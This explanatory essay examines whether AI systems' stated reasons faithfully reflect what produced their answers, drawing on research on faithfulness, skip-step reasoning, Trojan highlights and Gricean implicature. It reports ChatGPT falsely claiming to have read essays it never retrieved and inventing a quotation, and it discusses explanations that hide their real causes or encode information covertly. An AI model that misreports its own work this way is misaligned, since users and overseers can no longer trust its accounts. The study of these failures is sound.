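# Whether AI systems' stated reasons match what their outputs convey

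## The cause of an answer, the reason stated and the reason understood

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. A chatbot recommends one essay over another and adds a sentence about why, or a bank's software turns down a loan and sends the applicant an explanation. A stated reason, or explanation, is the text an AI system offers as the reason for its answer. How far anyone can rely on it depends on the fit between three things: the process that produced the answer, the content of the explanation, and the reader's uptake, or what the reader takes the explanation to say and imply.

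An exchange from 2025 shows how poorly the cause of an answer, the reason stated and the reason understood can match. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help her choose which of her essays to include in a letter to a literary agent. She later published screenshots in a blog post. *CALI Roundup, June 6, 2025* (2025), a City University of New York bulletin from the Critical AI Literacy Interest Group, dates the post to 1 June. ChatGPT's output invited her to send the pieces so that it could pick out the strongest. When Guinzburg asked how it would know, it replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would", and listed qualities such as voice, structure and originality. She sent a link to an essay on the publishing site Medium and got lavish praise for it. According to the philosophers Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić in *Chatbots Output Meaningful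 (but Problematic) Language* (2026), ChatGPT had not retrieved the essay.

Guinzburg grew suspicious when the comments on another essay left out Madonna and Instagram, both of which she had written about. She asked whether ChatGPT was actually reading her essays. It insisted that it was reading every word, and quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written. When she questioned it further, ChatGPT apologized and attributed the omissions to its failure to retrieve the essay from Substack, another publishing site. That explanation of the omissions was probably correct. But the apology also implied that ChatGPT had read the Medium pieces, and Stone and Stojnić point out that it had not, so a reader who accepted the correction would still have had a false belief about what ChatGPT had read.

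The evidence that ChatGPT read nothing comes from the conversation itself, chiefly the invented quotations, which are hard to explain if the system had received the text of the essays. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who publicised the exchange in *LLMs* (2025), wrote that the model "probably" was not reading the links, and that other models of the time, which could open links, might do better. The evidence is stronger for an incident from the year before, described by the software developer Simon Willison in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* (2024). An editor at the news site The Verge gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary, and ChatGPT invented one. The Verge's site settings blocked ChatGPT's browsing tool, so it could not have fetched the article.

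### How a language model generates text

ChatGPT runs on a language model, which is a very large neural network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) explain how such networks work, using the example of a credit-scoring program. The network consists of small units arranged in layers. Each unit applies a mathematical function to a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer, and each connection between units has a weight that sets how much it counts. To train the network, programmers feed it an old case, score its output by how far it is from a human credit assessor's verdict, and let the program make small changes to the weights that reduce the error. After this has been repeated on millions of old cases, the outputs come close to what the assessors would have said.

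A language model learns from text in much the same way, except that its task is to predict how the text continues. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After "The capital of Spain is", nearly all the probability falls on "Madrid". Developers then train the model further on human preferences. People rate alternative answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Stone and Stojnić stress that this procedure rewards text for being a suitable next turn in the conversation, which does not by itself tie the text to evidence. They also cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of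 chatbot output to conform to the user's wishes, which found that raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user.

This explains much of the Guinzburg exchange. A language model receives a link as a string of characters. It receives the text of the linked essay only if other software fetches the page and adds the text to the model's input. Without that step, the model had only Guinzburg's messages, the address and what it had learned in training, and a compliment was a very likely continuation. The model presumably produced its answer to "How will you know?" in the same way. In the human writing it was trained on, people who offer to judge essays do so by reading them, so that answer was likely regardless of what the software did next.

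Older text-generating software differs on this point. Stone and Stojnić mention the sign at a railway station that displays an automatic summary of the current service. Engineers build such programs to put input data into words, so when the sign reads "delayed", there is a record of a delay. No engineer has similarly programmed ChatGPT to explain what it did from a record of what it did. Its explanations may still be right. While generating a token, a language model can draw on its own earlier processing of the conversation through a mechanism called attention, so an explanation may well reflect that processing. Researchers have to test whether it does in a given case.

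### Reasoning before the answer and explaining after it

It also matters when the model generates the explanation. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model generates before its final answer. Because each new token depends on the text so far, the chain becomes part of the input for the answer. For example, a model asked for 17 times 24 might first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then generate 408 with both numbers in its input. The chain of thought can therefore be one of the causes of the answer. But the model might have generated 408 without this working, in which case the working looks like a derivation but did not produce the answer.

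A post-hoc explanation is one that the user asks for after the model has answered. It cannot have helped produce the answer, so at best it is an accurate report. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses a system in which one component makes the decision and a separate component, trained on example explanations, generates text to go with it. The text sounds right because the examples did, but nothing in the system guarantees that it matches the decision, so even an accurate report would be something of an accident.

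ChatGPT's promise to judge by reading was a forecast of its method, and its later assurance that it had read every word was a post-hoc explanation. Stone and Stojnić note that systems that generate a long chain of thought often abstract and summarise it before the user sees it. The user then reads only a summary, which can contain errors that the chain of thought did not.

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents what produced the answer, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in 2020, when the field often conflated the two. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still relies on their definitions, including their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Their worst case is a judge who sees a program's prediction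 that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing reason that played no part in the prediction. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If they are right, raters who see only the text during training can reward a plausible explanation but have no direct way to reward a faithful one.

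An explanation may be both faithful and plausible and still mislead the reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes programs that explain their verdict on a text by highlighting part of it. By the usual standard, the explanation is faithful because only the highlighted words reach the component that gives the verdict. But the program may encode the verdict in the position of the highlighting, which falls near the beginning of the text for one verdict and near the end for the other. A reader who looks for the reason in the meaning of the highlighted words will then misunderstand how the program reached its verdict.

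### A constructed case: Lucie's loan

The following case and its numbers are invented. The name Lucie comes from Cappelen and Dever's story about a mortgage applicant who is turned down because of a credit score that an AI system calculated.

Lucie applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system declines her application, and the letter she receives gives the reason: "because your credit history is short". The system has also declined 100 other applicants who resemble her. Suppose the bank runs those 100 applications again, changing only one entry each time. A longer credit history gets 20 of them approved, and a different postcode gets 60 approved. The two groups may overlap, so between 20 and 40 applicants would still be declined whichever change the bank tried.

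One applicant in five would get the loan if not for a short history, so a bank that defended its letter on these grounds would not be lying. But Lucie, given only this reason, will probably conclude that the bank will lend to her if she waits a few years and pays her bills on time. If all 100 applicants did this and nothing else about them changed, 80 would be refused again. Lucie will also not think to ask about her postcode, which makes the difference three times as often. Jacovi and Goldberg count disputing a decision among the main uses of an explanation, but Lucie cannot dispute the use of her postcode if she doesn't know the bank considered it.

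The letter names a factor that influences the system's decisions but omits one that influences them more, so it is faithful by a lenient standard but not by one that requires the most important factor. The figures don't settle whether the sentence is correct about Lucie herself, because the 100 applicants are similar but not identical to her, and she may or may not be like the 20 whom a longer history would help. The lenient standard is enough here, and by that standard the problem is the gap between what the letter says and what Lucie understood. Whether the wording invited her conclusion or she jumped to it depends on what the sentence implies beyond its literal content.

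Other letters would fail at other points. The table keeps the bank's system and its figures fixed, and varies the letter and Lucie's reading of it. Suppose also that income, savings and length of residence do not affect the outcome for applicants like her.

| Where the explanation fails | Reason in the letter | What Lucie concludes | Is she right about the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | "A longer history alone would be enough for 20 in 100 applicants like you, a different postcode alone for 60" | Her postcode is more likely than her history to be the obstacle | Yes |
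| Between words and reader | "because your credit history is short" | A longer history would probably get her the loan | No |
| Between cause and words | "because your income is too low" | A higher income would help | No |
| At both points | "because your income is too low" | Larger savings would help | No |
| At both points, and the errors cancel out | "because you moved to your address only recently" | Where she lives counts against her | Yes, by luck |

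The letter that gives her income as the reason is false, so Lucie may understand it perfectly and still be wrong about the bank's decision. Clearer wording would not help her, because the bank would have to find out what its system actually does. With the original letter, the bank could keep the sentence and add what it left out. The bank can't tell which correction it needs from a complaint that the explanation was "misleading".

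In the last row, the letter gives a false reason, the length of time at her address, but Lucie reads it in a hurry, takes it to mean the address itself, and so arrives at something true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a related case that is harder to dismiss as contrived, because the luck is systematic. A program marks the words on which it supposedly based each answer. It marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. The marks never explain how the program works, but users find answers with sensible-looking marks more convincing. Because those answers are the correct ones, users do better at their task with the marks than without them. They are right about which answers to trust, whereas Lucie is right about what the system used. In both cases, checking only the outcome would miss the false explanation. If the bank asked Lucie only whether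 her address had counted against her, it would record her answer as a success for the letter, and the error would go unnoticed until another applicant read the same sentence more carefully.

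## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Most definitions of faithfulness go back to a sentence in the first of Jacovi and Goldberg's two 2020 papers, where they wrote that a faithful interpretation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition. The definition does not specify what a model's reasoning process is or how anyone could compare it with a piece of text.

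Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests of faithfulness then in use and found three assumptions behind them. Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Researchers rely on this last assumption when they delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes.

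Jacovi and Goldberg left it to later work to determine whether these assumptions are true. The model assumption is easy to doubt, since two pupils can get every sum right by different methods. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same language model can give two different answers to the same prompt, with a different explanation each time, which makes it hard to determine when two models make the same predictions.

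### Consistency and intervention

A study of small networks turns the case of the two pupils into a pair of formal definitions. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on short chains of arithmetic such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The chain consists of a prompt e₁, one line of reasoning e₂ and a solution e₃. The arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round, so −1 becomes 96. The correct rule for getting from the prompt to the reasoning is f₁, and the correct rule for getting from the reasoning to the solution is f₂.

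A model has consistency-based faithfulness if, for every prompt, it generates the correct reasoning, f₁(e₁), and the correct solution, f₂(f₁(e₁)). A researcher can check this just by reading what the model wrote.

To measure intervention-based faithfulness, a researcher must change the reasoning line and see what the model does next. Let f̂₂(e₁, e₂) be the model's solution after prompt e₁ and reasoning e₂, whether or not that reasoning belongs with that prompt. In perfect stepwise reasoning, f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every combination, so the solution depends only on the reasoning line. In perfect skip-step reasoning, f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(f₁(e₁)), so the model ignores the reasoning line and works from the prompt. Wang and colleagues count a model as perfectly faithful if it reasons stepwise and always generates the correct reasoning line.

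A model that meets this condition must also be consistent. Its reasoning line is always correct, so for any prompt it writes f₁(e₁). It reasons stepwise, so it then applies f₂ to what it wrote and gets f₂(f₁(e₁)), the correct solution. But a consistent model may not meet the condition, because it could write a correct reasoning line and then work out the solution directly from the prompt. The table compares three constructed models, assuming each treats all other prompts the same way.

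| Model | Output for 2 × 9 − 19 | Solution if a researcher changes the reasoning to 50 − 19 | Consistency-based faithfulness | Intervention-based faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 18 − 19 → 96 | 31 | Yes | Yes |
| Skip-step | 18 − 19 → 96 | 96 | Yes | No |
| Stepwise, but multiplies wrongly | 17 − 19 → 95 | 31 | No | No |

The stepwise and skip-step models produce identical text until someone edits the reasoning. They are also a counterexample to the model assumption, if "predictions" means the answers to ordinary prompts.

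The model that multiplies wrongly gives bad arithmetic as its reasoning, but it did get 95 from that reasoning, so its explanation is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. The explanation fails both of Wang and colleagues' definitions, which require the reasoning to be correct. If the intervention-based definition didn't have that requirement, the model would meet it but still fail the consistency-based one, so meeting the first would no longer imply meeting the second.

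Correctness does not belong in a definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advised against evaluating explanations with human-provided correct answers, because people need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as its successes. Some recent papers still include it. *FACT-E* (2026) counts erroneous intermediate steps as a failure of faithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list soundness, meaning that the reasoning follows the appropriate standards, among four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. They concede, it seems rightly, that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason incorrectly. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the four conditions are jointly necessary.

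Wang and colleagues tested whether training could produce intervention-based faithfulness. The outcome was uncertain because a network trained only on correct chains can get a perfect score by computing the solution from the prompt, the reasoning line or both. They generated two million training chains for each network and replaced some of the numbers at random. After training, they put a random number into the reasoning line of test chains. When few training chains had a corrupted reasoning line, this change usually altered the solution, so the networks were using the line. Above a certain level of corruption, the change had little effect on the solution. They suggest that training favours the simpler rule when both rules work about equally well. Using the reasoning line is simpler because it leaves one operation to perform, while using the prompt leaves two.

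Interventions can mislead when they give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of a faithful attribution (a set of scores for how much each part of the input mattered). The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. If the second condition is applied to the arithmetic study, its cleanest result becomes its least secure. The networks trained on uncorrupted chains also responded to edited reasoning lines, but their training had included no lines that didn't fit the prompt, so their responses to such lines are weaker evidence of how they handle ordinary prompts.

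### Idle reasons and missing reasons

In perfect stepwise reasoning, the answer depends on the reasoning, and the prompt affects the answer only through that reasoning. In larger systems, an explanation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. An explanation should include everything that mattered to the answer and nothing that played no part in it.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a single condition to rule out both missing reasons and stated reasons that had no effect. Researchers insert a piece of text into a prompt, then check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. The explanation is faithful if and only if it mentions an insertion that changed the decision or leaves out one that didn't. The score for a whole dataset is the correlation between influence and mention, each recorded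 as 0 or 1. This score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A system that omits ten influential insertions and mentions five that had no influence gets the same score as one with those numbers reversed, if the systems are otherwise alike.

An explanation can be unfaithful by citing something that did not affect the answer or by leaving out something that did. On questions designed to reveal social bias, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that explanations from OpenAI's GPT models consistently cited what the people in the question had done, whether or not it affected the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation with both errors. A model calculating the perimeter of a triangle wrongly gives the longest side as 16, then adds the correct length, 13, without comment. The 16 played no part in the final sum, and the explanation leaves out whatever produced the 13.

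Researchers disagree about how much an omission should count against an explanation's faithfulness. Hint tests add a cue to the prompt and check whether a model swayed by the cue mentions it. They treat failure to mention it as unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A language model's computation is spread over a great many parts, and any account in sentences has to leave most of it out. Jacovi and Goldberg had made a similar point about interpretations in general. Because an interpretation is an approximation and loses information, it will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will find one. This is why they wanted faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree.

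The need to compress an explanation excuses omitting small causes, but it is a poor excuse for omitting a cue that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues also accept that a chain of thought need not report every computation, but they require it to disclose the critical causes. Zaman and Srivastava are still right that one omission doesn't make the rest of the text inaccurate. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this as a matter of logic, since a chain of thought can be necessary for the answer and still omit important information from the prompt. Separate figures for idle and missing reasons would preserve that distinction.

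Lucie's loan application shows that whether an explanation is faithful depends on what counts as influence. Between 20 and 40 of the 100 applicants like her would still be declined if the bank changed either the credit history or the postcode alone. If the bank applies the "if and only if" condition one entry at a time, neither entry influenced these decisions, and a faithful letter would mention neither. But some of these applicants might get the loan if both entries were different. To find out, the bank would have to change entries in pairs, and it may still miss other combinations. A verdict of faithful or unfaithful is therefore incomplete without a list of the changes tested, which is a good reason to name the family of interventions in the definition, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does.

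### When a faithful highlight misleads

In their second paper from 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that definitions of faithfulness must take readers into account, which the definitions so far have not done. Their case study is the highlighting program, or select-predict system, in which a selector marks some of the words and a predictor gives a verdict on those alone. If x is the text and h is the mask, a row of ones and zeros that records which words the selector marked, then the system's verdict is m(x) = mₚ(h ⊙ x), where mₚ is the predictor and h ⊙ x is the text with the unmarked words hidden. By the usual standard, the highlight is faithful because the predictor receives nothing else.

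A highlight whose position encodes the verdict is one example of what Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation, which carries information in a way its readers do not expect. The selector could also mark commas for one verdict and full stops for another. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, for classification without noise, a selector can encode the answer by marking a single feature of the input, provided there are at least as many features as possible answers. If training also penalises longer highlights, it favours this one-feature code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the same worry about systems in which one network describes a model's internal state in words and another reconstructs the state from the description. The two networks could come to use ordinary words as a code that no person can read.

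Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the masks of real systems contain this kind of information. They took systems trained by three published methods and trained a separate classifier to predict each system's decision from the mask alone, without the text. On IMDB film reviews, where a random guess between two verdicts is right 50% of the time, the classifier reached 69.11% accuracy with the masks from one method and 54.23% with those from another. But on a task with three possible answers, masks from the method that gave 69.11% on IMDB gave 33.45%, against 33.33% for guessing.

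Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this result shows only that nothing ensures that the predictor ignores the signal, not that the predictor uses it. The pattern could have an innocent cause. If dissatisfied reviewers tend to leave their complaints to the end, a faithful highlight of a negative review will also fall near the end, and the mask will reveal the verdict even though the predictor reads the words. In a further experiment with a better baseline, they tried to predict the decisions from the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, then did the same with the full text. For IMDB, the highlights gave 57.83% and the full text 51.22%, so the selection had apparently concentrated the signal. To find out whether the predictor relies on it, someone would have to alter the pattern while keeping the meaning of the highlighted words, and see whether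 the verdict changes.

A highlight can also fail without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative because "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data. If the film were about "Hawaii", the verdict would be positive. But the system's developers trained the selector to imitate the highlights that people produce, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. So the selector marks "disappointed", and the predictor, which sees only that word, returns "negative". The selector marks "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already made the verdict negative, so the marked word predicts the verdict as well as the hidden one does. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

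A defender of the original definition can reasonably reply that the highlight looks faithful only because the usual standard is applied to the predictor. As an explanation of the whole system, it omits the word that decided the verdict, and we can see this fault without a theory about readers. The Trojan is harder to answer this way, because the highlight shows exactly what the predictor received. The mistake arises when the reader assumes that the meaning of the words determined the output, so the argument for bringing in readers rests mostly on the Trojan.

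Jacovi and Goldberg reject the idea that an explanation should be plausible as well as faithful. They argue that someone who asks how a system reached a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right, and that persuasion does most harm when the decision was wrong. They draw instead on social psychology, which holds that people explain behaviour by identifying its causes and attributing intentions to whoever or whatever produced it. In a 1944 experiment, participants attributed intentions even to simple moving shapes. Readers also attribute intentions to highlights. They may take a highlight for a summary, made before the verdict and containing everything the verdict needs, or for evidence, picked out afterwards to support it. A select-predict system doesn't guarantee that either interpretation is correct, because the selector may in effect settle the verdict first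 and then mark whatever words will produce it.

Their condition of aligned faithfulness therefore has two requirements. The interpretation method must be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes causal information about the decision process. It must also be human-aligned, meaning that the model and the method conform to the intentions readers attribute to them. The Trojan does not meet the second requirement.

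Their remedy, predict-select-verify, changes the order of the stages so that the highlight can serve as evidence:

1. The predictor reads the whole text and gives its verdict.
2. The selector marks some of the words.
3. The predictor reads only the marked words, and the highlight is acceptable only if the verdict is the same as before.

The selector can no longer influence the verdict, so a code in its selections would serve no purpose. Accuracy doesn't fall either, whereas the select-predict systems made 13% to 22% more errors on IMDB than comparable classifiers that read the full text.

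However, the check guarantees only that the marked words are enough for the verdict, and they need not be the words that decided it. Suppose the predictor reads the whole review of the Iran film and returns "negative" because of the country's name. If "disappointed" alone would also produce "negative", the selector can mark that word and the check will succeed, but the reader won't learn that "Iran" decided the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight does not cover all the evidence the predictor considered, and they add a way for users to probe further. The user names a different verdict and marks words that support it, and the program finds the smallest addition that restores the original verdict. In one case, a system had filed a business story about a fault in Siemens phones under science and technology, and the procedure showed that it would have filed the story correctly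 without the headline.

### Judging an explanation by what the reader comes to believe

In a follow-up paper, *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) shift the focus further from the system to the reader. They judge an explanation by the mental model it gives the reader, meaning the reader's hypothesis about how the behaviour came about. The explanation succeeds if this mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system do not contradict it. Faithfulness helps an explanation meet this standard but is not necessary.

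The paper identifies four "folk concepts" that people use to make sense of behaviour. Its example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and the car, going too fast, hit an unseen bump and left the road. The sign, camera and debris are representation causes, because they affected how the software registered the world. The mistaken speed limit is the software's internal representation. The bump is an external cause, because it contributed to the crash without affecting what the software registered. The fourth concept is a contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

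Readers tend to fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a cat as a carnivore, with "whiskers" as the explanation. The reader assumes that the whiskers in the picture caused the label, but the model may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. The reader discovers the error when the model labels another animal a carnivore because it is standing in long grass.

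Ordinary users can check coherence by questioning the system again and revising their view if they notice a contradiction. But a false belief survives until someone makes an observation that contradicts it. Someone who watches the skip-step model solve any number of ordinary problems will believe that it uses its written reasoning, and will meet no contradiction until somebody edits a line. The paper accepts that coherence depends on how thoroughly people search for contradictions, and leaves it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a related approach but keeps the older term "faithful", which it applies to explanations that help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

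One objection to defining faithfulness by what readers understand is that the same explanation can be faithful for one reader and unfaithful for another. An engineer who knows that the position of a highlight encodes the verdict will read it correctly, but the same highlight will mislead a customer who doesn't. Under such a definition, no one could report how faithful an explanation is without naming an audience, and a company could raise its score by briefing its readers, without changing the system or the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg accept part of this objection, since they hold that the intentions readers attribute to a system vary with the task and the use.

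The objection loses much of its force if researchers score accuracy and alignment separately. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, provide a way to do this by dividing an explanation into evidence, which is information taken from the model, and an interpretation, which is a hypothesis about the part the evidence played. Evidence has no meaning by itself, so only an interpretation can have aligned faithfulness. In a Trojan highlight, the mask is the evidence. One interpretation is that the meaning of the marked words decided the verdict, and another is that their position did. Only the second is true of the system, regardless of the audience. Different audiences may adopt different interpretations, and researchers can find out which by asking them. Rizzo and colleagues similarly leave faithfulness to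 proofs and tests on the model, and plausibility to user studies.

A briefing by the company would then raise the alignment score among those who heard it without changing the accuracy of each interpretation. Someone has to interpret a highlight before anyone can test that interpretation. A sentence such as "because your credit history is short" already makes a claim about the cause of the decision, though a reader like Lucie may take it to claim more than it states.

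## What an explanation says and what it implies

Lucie took "because your credit history is short" to mean that there was no other obstacle. To tell whether the letter implied this, we need to separate what its words literally mean from what someone suggests by sending them. Most philosophers and linguists do this with concepts from Paul Grice.

### Meaning something by an utterance

The British philosopher Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began with sentences such as "Those spots mean measles". Nobody can add "but he hasn't got measles" without taking the first statement back. Remarks work differently, since a doctor who says "It's measles" means that it is measles even if she is wrong. Grice explained this kind of meaning through the speaker's intentions. In the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a speaker means that *p* by an utterance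 if and only if, for some audience, the speaker intends

- (a) that the utterance make the audience believe that *p*,
- (b) that the audience recognise intention (a), and
- (c) that this recognition be the audience's reason for believing that *p*.

Clause (a) is not enough by itself. Suppose Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect Smith. Jones wants to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not knowing that Jones left it. Clause (b) rules this out by requiring the speaker to want the audience to recognise the intention.

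The argument for clause (c) uses an example in which Andy shows Bob a photograph of Bob's wife being too familiar with another man. Andy may be open about what he wants Bob to believe, but Bob would believe it just as readily if he had found the photograph in a drawer. All three clauses hold in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), in which an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at night. You conclude that your own lights are off because you see that she wants you to think so.

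A highlight on a text is closer to the photograph, because it shows which words reached the predictor whether or not anyone wants to be believed. Lucie's letter shows her none of the computation, so she has to take the bank's word for it, and it is natural for her to ask what the sender wants her to believe. A reader can ask the same question about a language model's text, even though philosophers dispute whether a model can have communicative intentions.

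### Saying one thing and suggesting another

Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Barb said only that she has to work, but she meant that she isn't going. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this indirect way an implicature. He thought that hearers work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating in the purpose of the conversation, which involves observing maxims of four kinds:

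- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, and don't say anything for which you lack adequate evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A driver says she is low on petrol, and a passer-by tells her there is a station around the corner. She infers that he thinks it is open, because his remark would be irrelevant if he thought it was closed. But he could add "but I don't know whether it's open" without contradicting himself, and the suggestion would disappear. This cancellation test separates many implicatures from literal content, which a speaker can't deny in the same statement without contradiction.

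The maxim of quantity explains why "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all of them do. A speaker who knew that all athletes smoke would normally have said so.

### From "because" to "only because"

The literal content of the bank's reason is that Lucie's credit history is short and that this contributed to the refusal. It would be contradictory to write "because your credit history is short, although its length played no part". The sentence leaves open whether anything else contributed. Grice's pattern of reasoning takes Lucie from there to her conclusion:

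1. The bank has written that her short history contributed to the refusal.
2. The letter is supposed to tell her why the bank refused her, and she has no reason to think that the bank isn't trying to do that.
3. If another factor had mattered as much or more, she would need to know about it, and the bank could have named it in a few words.
4. The bank presumably knows what its system took into account. It could leave out such a factor and still be informative enough only if it thought there was none.
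5. The bank can expect her to reason like this, and has done nothing to stop her.
6. So the bank suggests that her short history was the only reason, or at least the decisive one.

The suggestion that the explanation is complete passes the cancellation test. "We declined your application because, among other things, your credit history is short" is not a contradiction, and nobody would take it for a complete account. This is good but not conclusive evidence that completeness is an implicature. "Because" might have two senses, "for a reason" and "for the one reason", and the extra words might only show which one the writer meant. Linguists have had the same argument about whether "or" has a separate sense that excludes "both". Grice advised against assuming an extra sense where general principles of conversation already explain the interpretation, as they seem to here.

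Steps 2 and 4 can both fail. In *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, Saul (2002) imagines a professor who writes a job reference that praises only a student's punctuality and typing, expecting readers to infer that the student is a poor philosopher. But the readers have heard that the professor always writes uncooperative letters, so they have no reason to infer anything from what she left out. An applicant who knows that banks give one standard reason for each refusal is in a similar position.

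Step 4 fails if the writer doesn't know the rest. In Grice's example, a man planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. Likewise, someone who doubts that the bank understands its own system should conclude that the letter gives the only reason the bank could find. That doubt is reasonable for many AI systems, especially for a language model explaining its own answer.

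More generally, this kind of reasoning can derive implications that aren't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Several athletes smoke" is more informative than "Some athletes smoke", yet nobody who says "some" suggests that "several" would be false. In Lucie's case, the same pattern can even yield the opposite conclusion. "Only because your credit history is short" is more informative than "because your credit history is short". The bank didn't write "only", so by the maxim of quantity it suggests that there were other reasons. We reject this derivation and accept the other one mainly because we already know how people tend to read such letters.

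The philosopher Wayne Davis thinks many implicatures of this kind rest on convention, and that people learn what a phrasing customarily suggests much as they learn vocabulary. If he is right, the six steps show how Lucie could defend her reading, but not that it is the usual one. Establishing that would require evidence from readers.

### True but misleading

The figures for the 100 similar applicants leave open the possibility that either a longer history or a different postcode would have been enough on its own to get Lucie approved. If so, the letter is literally true of her, and waiting for a longer history would work. But she still wouldn't learn that a different postcode would have been enough.

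Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading in such cases. If Barb knew that she didn't have to work, she lied to Alan. If she did have to work but was going to the party anyway, she may have misled him, but what she said was true.

*Conversational Implicature* (Kasmirli, 2016) describes a well-known American legal case on this distinction. In 1966 the film producer Samuel Bronston testified under oath about the assets of his bankrupt company. A lawyer asked whether he had ever had any accounts in Swiss banks. Bronston replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury. The trial court had told the jurors that a person who enters a shop 50 times in a day but testifies to entering five times may be guilty, even though the testimony is technically true.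 In 1973 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a true answer is not perjury even if it implies something false, and that the questioner should have challenged the evasive reply.

Like the shopper's answer, the bank's letter gives a true part of the story as if it were the whole. But the Supreme Court's reason for leniency is much weaker for the bank. Bronston's questioner was a lawyer who could ask him follow-up questions in person, whereas Lucie has only a letter and doesn't know there is a postcode to ask about.

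If the bank knew about the postcode and hoped she wouldn't find out, it deliberately misled her without lying. To show that a language model lied, we would also have to show that it believed its statement was false.

### Which content a test should score

An omission makes an explanation inaccurate only if the explanation states or suggests that nothing comparable is missing. Researchers who count omissions as unfaithfulness usually treat every explanation as if it claimed to be complete. For example, one condition counts an explanation as faithful if and only if it mentions exactly the insertions that changed the decision. This condition gives the same score to "because your credit history is short" and "because, among other things, your credit history is short".

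The table applies this to the version of Lucie for whom either change would have been enough. As before, her income, savings and length of residence made no difference.

| Reason in the letter | Literal content | What the wording suggests | Does a missing postcode count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because your credit history is short" | True | Nothing else mattered as much (false) | Yes, as misleading |
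| "because, among other things, your credit history is short" | True | Her history was perhaps the main reason (unsupported) | Not as a claim to completeness |
| "only because your credit history is short" | False | Nothing further | Yes, as a false statement |
| "because of your short credit history and your postcode" | True | Nothing else mattered as much (true) | Nothing is missing |

The second letter is still flawed. A writer who gives only one of several reasons would normally choose the most important, so Lucie may wrongly conclude that her history mattered more than her postcode.

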